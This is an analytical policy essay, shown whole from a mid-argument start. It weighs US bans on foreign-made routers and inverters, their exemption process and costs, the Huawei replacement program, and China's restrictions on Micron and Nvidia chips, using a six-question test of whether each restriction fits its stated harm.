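Officials have made other exceptions that are sensible but hard to reconcile with an immediate danger. Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reports that cable internet companies may make changes to foreign-made routers, as AT&T already could. The ban also doesn't cover routers for the federal government's exclusive use. Wallsten infers that officials think procurement reviews can manage the risk there, and he asks why something similar wouldn't work for consumers.

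The router ban leaves out some devices with a much better documented problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points to cheap Android television boxes that came with preinstalled malware and ended up in large criminal networks. Someone tampered with these boxes before sale, which supports the general worry about supply chains. EFF calls the ban a "blunt instrument" because it treats makers with good security records the same as those with bad ones, while missing the connected devices most active in such attacks. The group would prefer to ban models and manufacturers known to be dangerous.

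### What an applicant for an exemption must supply

Almost every home router is foreign-made under the agencies' definition, so the exemption process largely determines which new ones Americans can buy. A maker applies to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval," which lasts up to 18 months. The guidance for applicants gives a better idea of what officials are trying to prevent than the determination does.

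| Requested information | Harm it helps assess |
|---|---|
| Owners with 5 percent or more, directors' nationalities, any foreign government influence | Sabotage and data collection |
| Origin of the firmware; who owns the technology and provides updates | Sabotage and data collection |
| Full parts list with countries of origin; sole suppliers and backup plans | Dependence |
| Reasons for not manufacturing in the United States | Loss of domestic industry |
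| Dated plan for US production, with spending, jobs and quarterly progress reports | Loss of domestic industry, partly dependence |
| Not requested: security test results, speed of repairing flaws, years of promised updates | Hacking through accidental flaws |

The last row is the most surprising because the agencies' evidence is about hacking. They took their definition of "router" from a NIST report whose title begins *Recommended Cybersecurity Requirements*. Those requirements would make a suitable checklist, but the agencies don't ask applicants whether their routers meet them. Officials may request more information, so they could still ask for test results, but applicants can't know whether good results would help.

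The ownership questions are sensible, but they seem inconsistent with a ban that applies regardless of nationality. If officials need to know who controls the maker before they can judge the risk, then the risk depended on control from the start.

According to the guidance, officials will judge "the applicant's commitment to establishing trusted manufacturing capacity in the United States," along with security and supply risks, and then decide whether the producer poses an unacceptable risk. A promise to build a US factory therefore counts as evidence that a router is safe. Wallsten calls the process "industrial policy masquerading as a national security framework."

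A hypothetical Finnish router maker has an excellent security record and no plans to leave Finland. A second maker is slow to repair flaws but promises to open a factory in Ohio in three years. The second company has the stronger application under the published criteria, although approval would not make its routers any harder to hack.

Officials let companies sell routers while building American factories, which suggests that, for most applicants, officials are more worried about where the routers come from than about what is inside them. They would have no reason to allow these sales if they believed a model contained a backdoor. Asking for a plan to build an American factory is defensible, because the factory would reduce dependence on foreign ones, American authorities could inspect it, and it might make tampering during assembly less likely. But these benefits begin only when the factory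 opens, and an approval lasts no more than 18 months.

Trading exemptions for investment also gives officials an incentive to write broad bans. A broad ban brings in more applicants, each with a reason to offer a factory. A precise ban would exempt safe products automatically, leaving officials less to bargain over. EFF worries that large companies will be able to afford American plants, while others try to win favor with the officials who grant exemptions.

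Officials have often granted exemptions. The first four approvals, in March 2026, went to three drones and a set of drone radios, controllers and software. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, records exemptions for robots on five dates between September 18 and December 2, 2026. The November 6 round also included routers and inverters. These exemptions make the bans less absolute than they look, but an exemption without a published reason doesn't help later applicants work out what made the device acceptable.

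### Two changes to the inverter ban

The inverter ban had many of the same problems, but officials corrected one of them within a month. In its July 28 notice, the FCC (2026) quoted a determination in which agencies named nearly the same two harms as they had for routers, a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk. This time the agencies described how an attack could work. Inverters have remote connections, so foreign companies might turn them off or use them to collect data, and hackers might exploit them.

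On August 20, the FCC (2026) announced that the Pentagon had reconsidered which inverters were dangerous and issued a new definition. The ban now covers only inverters designed to work alongside the public grid. The Pentagon reasoned that an inverter that can't connect to the grid, such as one in a remote cabin, could cause only local problems. It also clarified that a remote link can be wired or wireless, and that the ban includes inverters built to accept a communications part later.

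The revised definition fits a clear threat model, in which someone sends commands through a remote link to many inverters at once and the grid loses power faster than it can respond. This attack only works on inverters that have a remote link and are connected to the grid. The wired-link provision expanded the ban and the grid provision narrowed it, but both made the ban match the threat more closely. The Pentagon could make these corrections because the agencies had been specific enough that they could be wrong about a particular inverter.

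An off-grid inverter with a Wi-Fi connection could still collect data about its owner, which was one of the dangers in the July determination. By exempting such inverters, the Pentagon effectively decided, without discussing it, that this danger was not serious enough to justify a ban. That is probably correct, since an inverter's data reveals little beyond how much power a building uses and when.

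The other change concerned inverters eligible for the federal tax credit under section 45X, which companies can claim for making certain energy equipment in the United States. The Pentagon determined that these inverters do not pose the unacceptable risks it had found in July. It reasoned that Congress and the President had chosen to reward them as domestic production, so officials should not treat them as foreign-produced.

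As a security condition, the credit excludes inverters made with material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity," a category that covers companies tied to China and a few other governments. This reduces the chance that a hostile government controls the maker. But the Pentagon's reasoning does not address who can send commands to an inverter or how well its software resists hackers, and an inverter that qualifies for the credit can still have a remote link and a serious software flaw. The exemption therefore suits the goal of protecting American factories better than the goal of preventing blackouts.

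The July definition of "foreign-produced" has the same weakness. Under the Buy American standard, an inverter counts as domestic if a company makes it in the United States and more than 65 percent of the cost of its components is domestic. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Suppose an American factory builds an inverter from $1,000 of parts, $700 of them American, and adds a $15 cellular radio from a Chinese company that isn't on the Covered List. The inverter counts as domestic, even though the radio is the most likely path for an attack. An American-built inverter with $600 of American parts and $400 of German parts does not count as domestic unless it qualifies for the tax credit.

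Routers face a different test, which counts design as production, so a router designed in China but built in Texas is still foreign-produced. This test fits the risk of hacking better, since designers have more influence over software than assembly workers do. If officials had agreed on one harm to prevent, they would have had little reason to define "foreign" so differently for two connected devices.

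### The case for banning whole categories

The main argument for broad bans is that narrow ones leave gaps. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors tough measures against China, has documented several. After the FCC put Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision on the list, models it had already approved stayed on the market. In comments to the FCC, FDD argued that this equipment was often functionally the same as the banned models and still received software from its makers. The FCC then moved on June 26, 2026, to bar imports of the older equipment, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). Listed companies' components also enter the country inside other brands' devices, and FDD (2026) says thousands of authorized devices containing them are in use.

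Licensing is another way around a ban. In 2024 a Texas company, Anzu Robotics, began selling drones made in Malaysia and based on technology licensed from DJI. A ban that named only DJI or covered only drones from China would not have applied to them. The best reason to cover production in every foreign country is that a company can move final assembly to a friendly country much faster than officials can amend a list.

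Defenders can also argue that origin is easier to check than intent. An inspector can visit a factory or read a parts list, but nobody can prove how a company would respond to a secret order from its government, and the company itself may not know until it receives one. A rule based on origin also lets officials act without accusing a particular firm and waiting for a court to examine the accusation.

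FDD (2025) goes further, urging the FCC to adopt the "broadest possible prohibitions" partly because uncertainty about what the FCC might ban next would scare American firms into dropping listed companies' equipment. This would probably work, but the same fear can lead firms to drop safe suppliers, and it gives them no information about which product features are dangerous.

These arguments make a strong case against badly drafted bans on named companies, but they don't support a ban as broad as the one on routers. FDD's evidence concerns companies with long records, such as Huawei, which was reportedly able to disrupt communications near American nuclear bases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), which defends the drone listing, also stresses the dangers of two specific companies, DJI and Autel.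 None of this evidence shows that a Finnish router or a Norwegian drone is a threat.

Officials can also close loopholes in bans on named companies without banning every foreign manufacturer. The provision Congress wrote about DJI and Autel extends to their joint ventures and licensing partners, so it could cover a company like Anzu. The component rule covers listed companies' chips in any manufacturer's product. Both require more investigation than a rule based on origin because they involve tracing contracts and parts. But origin is also hard to check when a router's design, chips, software and assembly come from four countries. Under the exemption guidance, officials already ask manufacturers for most of the information that a more targeted ban would require.

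The remaining argument is about speed. Wallsten compares the router ban with the FCC's earlier handling of Huawei. The FCC put the first companies on the list in March 2021, proposed rules that June, and adopted them in November 2022 after taking public comments. The rules barred new equipment from two of the five Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, but let Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera propose safeguards for theirs. With routers, the FCC acted three days after receiving the determination, without asking for comments or publishing a cost estimate.

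Wallsten calls the comparison a "controlled experiment," which overstates it. The threats had changed by 2026, and the slower process left the gaps in coverage that FDD describes. He also concedes that the law may not let the FCC refuse a listing. He argues more convincingly that acting quickly gained little, since the ban doesn't affect routers already in use. The FCC could have listed routers at once and still asked for comments on how to apply the ban, as it did with Huawei.

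### What the bans cost

CCIA, the technology trade association, has estimated the cost of the FCC's restrictions at $5.3 billion and, on its blog Project DISCO, at about $4.4 billion over five years for the restrictions based on where companies make their products. The second figure covers supply chain costs to American businesses and consumers as companies find new parts, redesign products or move factories. It doesn't subtract any benefit from better security, and it will depend on how many exemptions officials grant, which was hard to predict in 2026.

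CCIA has an interest in a high estimate because its members include Amazon and Google, which sell routers made abroad. CCIA argues that a more targeted approach would achieve the same security for a fraction of the cost, because equipment from close allies doesn't raise the same concerns.

Even if the lower figure is right, the yearly cost of $880 million, or about $7 for each American household, is not enormous. If a major attack on infrastructure would cause $50 billion in damage, the bans would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1.8 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a rule that leaves old routers in place and doesn't test new ones. The calculation would differ for a grid-connected inverter with a remote link, for which officials have described how the attack would happen.

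## How to test a restriction against the stated harm

The Pentagon could correct its inverter ban within a month because officials had described an attack that depends on a remote link and a grid connection. Anyone can check other restrictions in much the same way by asking six questions in order:

1. Which harm do officials want to prevent?
2. By what path would the product cause it?
3. How much of that path does the restriction remove?
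4. Would a cheaper measure remove as much?
5. What does the restriction cost, and what new risks does it create?
6. What would have to change for officials to lift it?

Suppose a government proposes to ban one foreign maker's security cameras because a foreign intelligence service could use them to see who enters sensitive buildings. The cameras send video to the maker's servers, and the foreign government can demand it from the maker. A camera at a car wash also sends its video there but records little that a spy would want, so only a fraction of the cameras could cause this harm.

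A sales ban would stop new cameras at both kinds of site but leave the installed ones running. A ban on federal purchases would be better targeted but would miss other public buildings. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that between 2015 and 2021 at least 1,681 American state and local bodies bought equipment that Section 889 bars federal agencies from buying. Some bought it before Congress passed that law in 2018, so the figure overstates how much the federal ban missed. But only five states had limits of their own.

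The owners of sensitive buildings could instead keep the cameras off the internet and store the video on site, which blocks the first step of the path. This may cost much less than replacing the cameras. The Takshashila Institution points out that few regions outside East Asia can make their own cameras, and that replacing a whole system means paying for reconfiguration and new security certification as well as for the cameras. It suggests replacing cameras only in the most critical sectors. A broad ban could also create a new risk if it stopped the maker from updating cameras still in use.

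Officials might agree to lift the ban if the maker were sold to owners outside the foreign government's reach, or if a new design let buyers block every outside connection. If they can't name any change that would lead them to lift it, they probably object to the country rather than the camera. That can be reasonable, but they should then defend the ban as a policy toward that country and review it when relations change.

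### Which measures reduce which harms

| Measure | Access to classified systems | Sabotage of civilian infrastructure | Data collection | Cut-off of supply | Loss of domestic industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Strong | Only in systems the government buys | Mostly officials' data | Little | Some, if it guarantees orders for domestic makers |
| Sales ban | Little beyond a procurement ban | Some, if the replacements are safer | Some, if the maker receives the data | Causes a shortage if it moves faster than other suppliers can | Some, if domestic makers fill the gap |
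| Security testing | Some | Good against accidental flaws, weak against hidden functions | Can reveal unexpected transfers | None | None |
| Network separation | Strong against spying, weaker against sabotage | Strong where it is practical | Strong where it is practical | None | None |
| Data rules | Little | None | Good against companies that obey them | None | None |
| Stockpiles | None | Spare parts speed up repairs | None | Strong for goods that keep | Buys time to rebuild |
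| Second suppliers | Little | Limits how much one maker can disable | Little | Strong, if the first supplier's government can't stop them | Only if they are domestic |
| Tariffs | None | Little | Little | Some, if buyers move to safer sources | Some, at a cost to manufacturers that use the product |

Few of these measures help with more than one or two harms, mainly because some harms come from having a product and others from being unable to get it. Removing a suspect product makes misuse less likely but a shortage more likely, and stockpiling does the opposite. Network separation helps with spying, remote sabotage and data collection because all three usually need a connection, but it does not help with shortages.

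Tariffs are badly suited to addressing security flaws. A 25 percent tariff reduces the number of suspect devices people buy, but a power company can still pay it and connect one of those devices to its control room.

Combining the harms into a single score hides these conflicts. The Takshashila Institution proposes scoring each product together with its use and choosing among four levels of restriction: none, voluntary certification, mandatory checks before use, and exclusion. Considering the use improves on bans by country. But the institution counts both tampering and disrupted supply as threats to hardware security, and a high score for either leads toward exclusion. If the worry is that a country might stop selling its products, excluding them causes the shortage sooner.

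### When a ban pays for itself

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a major attack through a particular product. A break-even calculation partly avoids this problem by working out how high the chance would have to be for a ban to be worth its cost. In 2003, American budget officials recommended that regulators use this method when benefits are hard to measure.

Let C be the yearly cost of the ban, L the loss from a successful attack, r the share of the risk that the ban removes, and p the yearly chance of a successful attack without the ban. The ban prevents an average loss of p × r × L each year, so it pays when:

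p > C / (r × L)

With invented figures of $1 billion for C, $50 billion for L and 0.4 for r, the threshold is 1 / (0.4 × 50), or 5 percent a year. That amounts to about a 40 percent chance of at least one attack in ten years, which may be an easier number to argue about. The other cases in this table are invented too:

| Case | C | L | r | Ban or measure pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1 billion | $50 billion | 0.4 | 5% a year |
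| Ban removes little of the risk | $1 billion | $50 billion | 0.1 | 20% a year |
| Attack is ten times worse | $1 billion | $500 billion | 0.4 | 0.5% a year |
| Network separation instead of a ban | $0.1 billion | $50 billion | 0.3 | 0.7% a year |

The last case matters most because officials usually have options besides a ban or doing nothing. If the yearly chance of attack were 10 percent, the ban would prevent an average loss of $2 billion a year at a cost of $1 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. Network separation would prevent $1.5 billion at a cost of $0.1 billion, for a net gain of $1.4 billion. The ban costs $0.9 billion more than network separation and removes another tenth of the risk, so the extra cost is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of attack exceeds 18 percent.

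The value of r deserves more attention. Officials tend to describe how terrible an attack would be, which concerns L, and to assume that the ban would prevent it. For a ban on new models, r starts near zero. If owners replace a tenth of their equipment each year, r rises to 0.4 over ten years and averages about 0.2, while the costs begin immediately. This raises the threshold for that decade from 5 percent to 10 percent.

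### What the calculation leaves out

Experts may disagree about p by a factor of ten. If one estimates 1 percent a year, another estimates 10 percent, and a government gives them equal weight, the average is 5.5 percent, and the expected benefit of the ban in the starting case barely exceeds its cost. The calculation is more useful when every serious estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. A government may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

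The formula also leaves out attackers' ability to adapt. An attacker who finds one path closed will look for another, as Volt Typhoon did when it built a new network after the FBI disrupted its old one. If half of the attacks a ban blocks then succeed by another route, r falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the threshold doubles to 10 percent.

Deterrence can lower the threshold. If the ban makes attacks so much harder that a quarter of them never start, the remaining risk is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 percent of what it was, and the threshold drops to about 3.6 percent. But a ban can also weaken deterrence. A country whose companies earn a lot of money from American customers risks losing that income if it attacks them, and the ban leaves it with less to lose. The country may also retaliate against the ban, and C should include that cost.

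### The American program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment

Governments seldom compare what a restriction cost with what they expected it to cost. That comparison can be made for the FCC's program to pay small carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. In 2020 the estimated cost was $1.8 billion, according to The Verge's *The cost of ripping and replacing Chinese cellular equipment has ballooned*. Carriers then applied for $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion, nearly 2.8 times the original figure. Some of the increase came about because Congress had since allowed larger carriers to apply. If the invented ban's cost grew in the same proportion, its threshold would rise from 5 percent a year to about 14 percent.

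Work went slowly while the money was short. Congress's first $1.9 billion covered only about 39.5 percent of approved costs, and by January 2024 just five companies had finished, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC* (2024). The FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion in March 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the agency has since repaid the loan from a radio-frequency auction that raised $3.572 billion. The program still has a cost, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

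Most carriers had until May 8, 2026, to finish. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), they had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications (42 percent) by mid-June, and most of the rest had extensions. By late May the FCC had approved claims for $1.49 billion, so nobody yet knows whether the final bill will reach $4.98 billion. About 35 percent of the carriers that sent updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others blamed shortages of workers, bad weather and slow permits.

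These figures measure how much equipment carriers have removed, which is the program's legal purpose, but not how much safer the networks are. The FCC has met its performance targets, but they cover how quickly staff review claims and how well the program avoids improper payments, not security. Staff started reviewing a claim within two days on average in early 2026, and less than 0.1% of payments were improper.

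Security is hard to measure because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen, but the FCC could report how many sites near military bases still have the old equipment, or how many replacement devices have known flaws that the carrier hasn't fixed. If a carrier replaces a Huawei router with an American one and never updates it, the FCC can record the project as finished even though the new router is a target for Salt Typhoon.

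### Secret evidence and the burden of proof

Officials sometimes have good reasons to withhold their evidence. A report that a company planted a backdoor might come from a spy inside the company, and publishing the details could identify him. But officials can answer most of the six questions without revealing such secrets. They can usually name the harm, describe the general path to it and explain why cheaper measures would fail. They can also say whether their evidence concerns something a maker has done, something it could do, or an order its government could give.

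American judges defer most readily to predictions about what foreign governments will do, which they have little basis for making themselves. They defer less on what a law means, whether officials followed the required procedure, and whether the stated reasons support the decision. The D.C. Circuit deferred fairly heavily to the Pentagon's judgment in the Anthropic case, but other courts have been stricter. In March 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied on an award the Chinese government gave Xiaomi's founder and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and the judge found this evidence far too weak. The Pentagon dropped the listing two months later.

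Public evidence can be enough to judge a restriction, even when the government also has classified evidence. In the TikTok case, officials gave the Supreme Court classified material that the company's lawyers could not see. The justices upheld the law without relying on that material, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased they had declined to consider it.

A reader who can't see the secret evidence for a restriction can still test it by assuming that the evidence is as strong as possible. Suppose the evidence proves that one router maker planted a backdoor. That would justify banning the maker's products and removing those already in use, but not banning a different company's routers or leaving the compromised ones in people's homes. If even the strongest evidence wouldn't justify a restriction, the reader can conclude that it doesn't fit the stated harm without seeing the file.

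Readers can also compare the stated harm with officials' behavior, since long grace periods, continued government use and exemptions in return for new factories are all hard to square with fear of an imminent attack. Private investigators also publish evidence of how attackers get in. According to Wallsten, Cisco's researchers reported that most of the Salt Typhoon break-ins they reviewed involved stolen login details, not software flaws. Cisco has an interest in that conclusion, and the NSA put more emphasis on known flaws, but attackers can use either method without the manufacturer's cooperation.

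A public process can also bring in facts that intelligence agencies don't have. When the FCC wrote its rules on Huawei and other Chinese companies, manufacturers argued that basic radios should not count as broadband equipment. Wallsten reports that in response, the FCC added a limit that was not in its original proposal, covering handsets only if they could connect at 200 kilobits per second or more. The FCC also answered the companies' constitutional objections in writing, which gave courts something to review.

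How much proof officials should need depends on what they want to do. A government choosing equipment for its own secret networks can reject a supplier on suspicion alone, like any cautious buyer. A ban on private sales overrides other people's choices, so officials should have to show a plausible path to the stated harm and explain why cheaper measures wouldn't be enough. Ordering people to remove equipment that already works is the most expensive step and needs the strongest evidence. Officials don't need to wait for an attack, since they can show that a path exists and who controls it before anyone uses it.

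### Micron and Nvidia in China

Another way to test an argument for a restriction is to swap the countries. American officials argue roughly that a Chinese maker must obey its government, that Chinese hackers have attacked American networks, and that nobody can inspect every chip, so Chinese equipment should stay out of important systems. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American equipment and add that US intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers. Anyone who accepts the argument from one government has to accept it from the other or point to a difference that matters.

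In March 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened a review of the American memory chip maker Micron. In May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) quoted the regulator's finding of "serious network security risks." The South China Morning Post reported that the regulator did not disclose what the risks were or which products had them. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact," according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

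It is hard to see how an ordinary memory chip could be used for spying, since it holds data for a processor and has no network connection of its own. Storage drives, however, run their own software and could in principle hide something. Dependence is a more plausible harm. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) notes that Chinese reviewers may also consider "the risk of supply disruptions due to political, diplomatic, and trade factors." That risk was realistic, because Washington had cut Huawei off from advanced chips less than three years earlier.

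China announced no such review of Samsung or SK hynix, South Korean companies that sell similar chips. If regulators had been worried about memory chips in general, they would have had reason to examine all three companies. Singling out Micron better fits a fear that the US government could give the company orders. It also fits retaliation, since DigiChina found that Chinese commentators widely accused Micron of lobbying for US restrictions on Chinese companies.

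In one respect, China's written procedure is closer to the six questions than the American router ban is. An infrastructure operator has to apply for review of a particular product for a particular use, so equipment approved for a factory might still be rejected for the center of the power grid. But regulators apparently judged Micron as a whole company instead. They can also start a review for reasons that the rules don't list.

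On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). As evidence, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, opposed proposals to require kill switches.

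The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May that had not advanced since, is fair evidence that some American politicians wanted to track chips, but not that the H20 contained a tracker. Similarly, China's 2017 intelligence law shows what Beijing could demand from a company, but not what the company has done. Someone who finds the Chinese case against the H20 flimsy should expect American officials to offer more evidence than that law.

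Later in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That emphasis is consistent with a fear of backdoors, since it focuses on the users a backdoor could harm most.

### China's current rules on foreign AI chips

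Outsiders know about China's restrictions on foreign AI chips mostly from press reports of instructions to companies. The strictest reported rule applies to state-funded data centers. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), citing two unnamed people, reports that authorities told these centers to use only Chinese AI chips and required those less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips already installed.

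Private companies face a quota in practice. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20. Applicants had to state how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under case-by-case import licenses. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company was allowed to buy under its US license had to stay outside mainland China.

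By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the lack of approval to concern about relying on American technology. Officials were reportedly willing to allow H200s for training new models but wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for running models. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

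The six questions give a mixed result here, much as they do for American bans. If regulators had found a working kill switch in Nvidia's chips, they probably would not have let the country's biggest internet companies install thousands of closely related chips. Dependence explains the rules much better than a kill switch does, and the evidence for it is public. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On November 16, 2026, it announced that data centers outside the United States would need a license to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Chinese companies got roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power from such centers.

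Protecting domestic industry is plainly a motive too. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China was drafting a plan for a national network of data centers that would cost about $295 billion over five years and use 80 percent Chinese technology.

China's shortage of AI chips is partly of its own making. Nvidia supplied 55 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025. By late 2026 the leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98 percent of capacity, and Kok and colleagues report that some buyers faced waits of more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. According to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $890,000) in mainland China in October, about three times as much as a year earlier. American export controls and Beijing's refusal to let in chips that were already in Hong Kong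 both contributed to that increase.

### Where the two cases differ

Differences in the two countries' laws and conduct still matter when you swap them. American companies can fight their government in open court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. China also requires companies to report new security flaws to the government, and the United States has no equivalent rule for companies in general. Public evidence that China's hackers prepared to sabotage American water and power systems gives Americans a strong reason to worry about Chinese control of equipment in those systems.

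These differences matter less from Beijing's perspective. US law gives foreigners abroad little protection from American surveillance, and a court that protects Apple's rights doesn't necessarily protect a bank in Shanghai. The two countries hardly differ on the risk of dependence, because both governments have openly used export controls to cut off supplies. Both can therefore have sound reasons to limit their reliance on each other, and neither side's reason weakens the other's.

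The symmetry fails most clearly for products from third countries. A Chinese or American official who wanted to exclude Finnish routers would need evidence about Finland.
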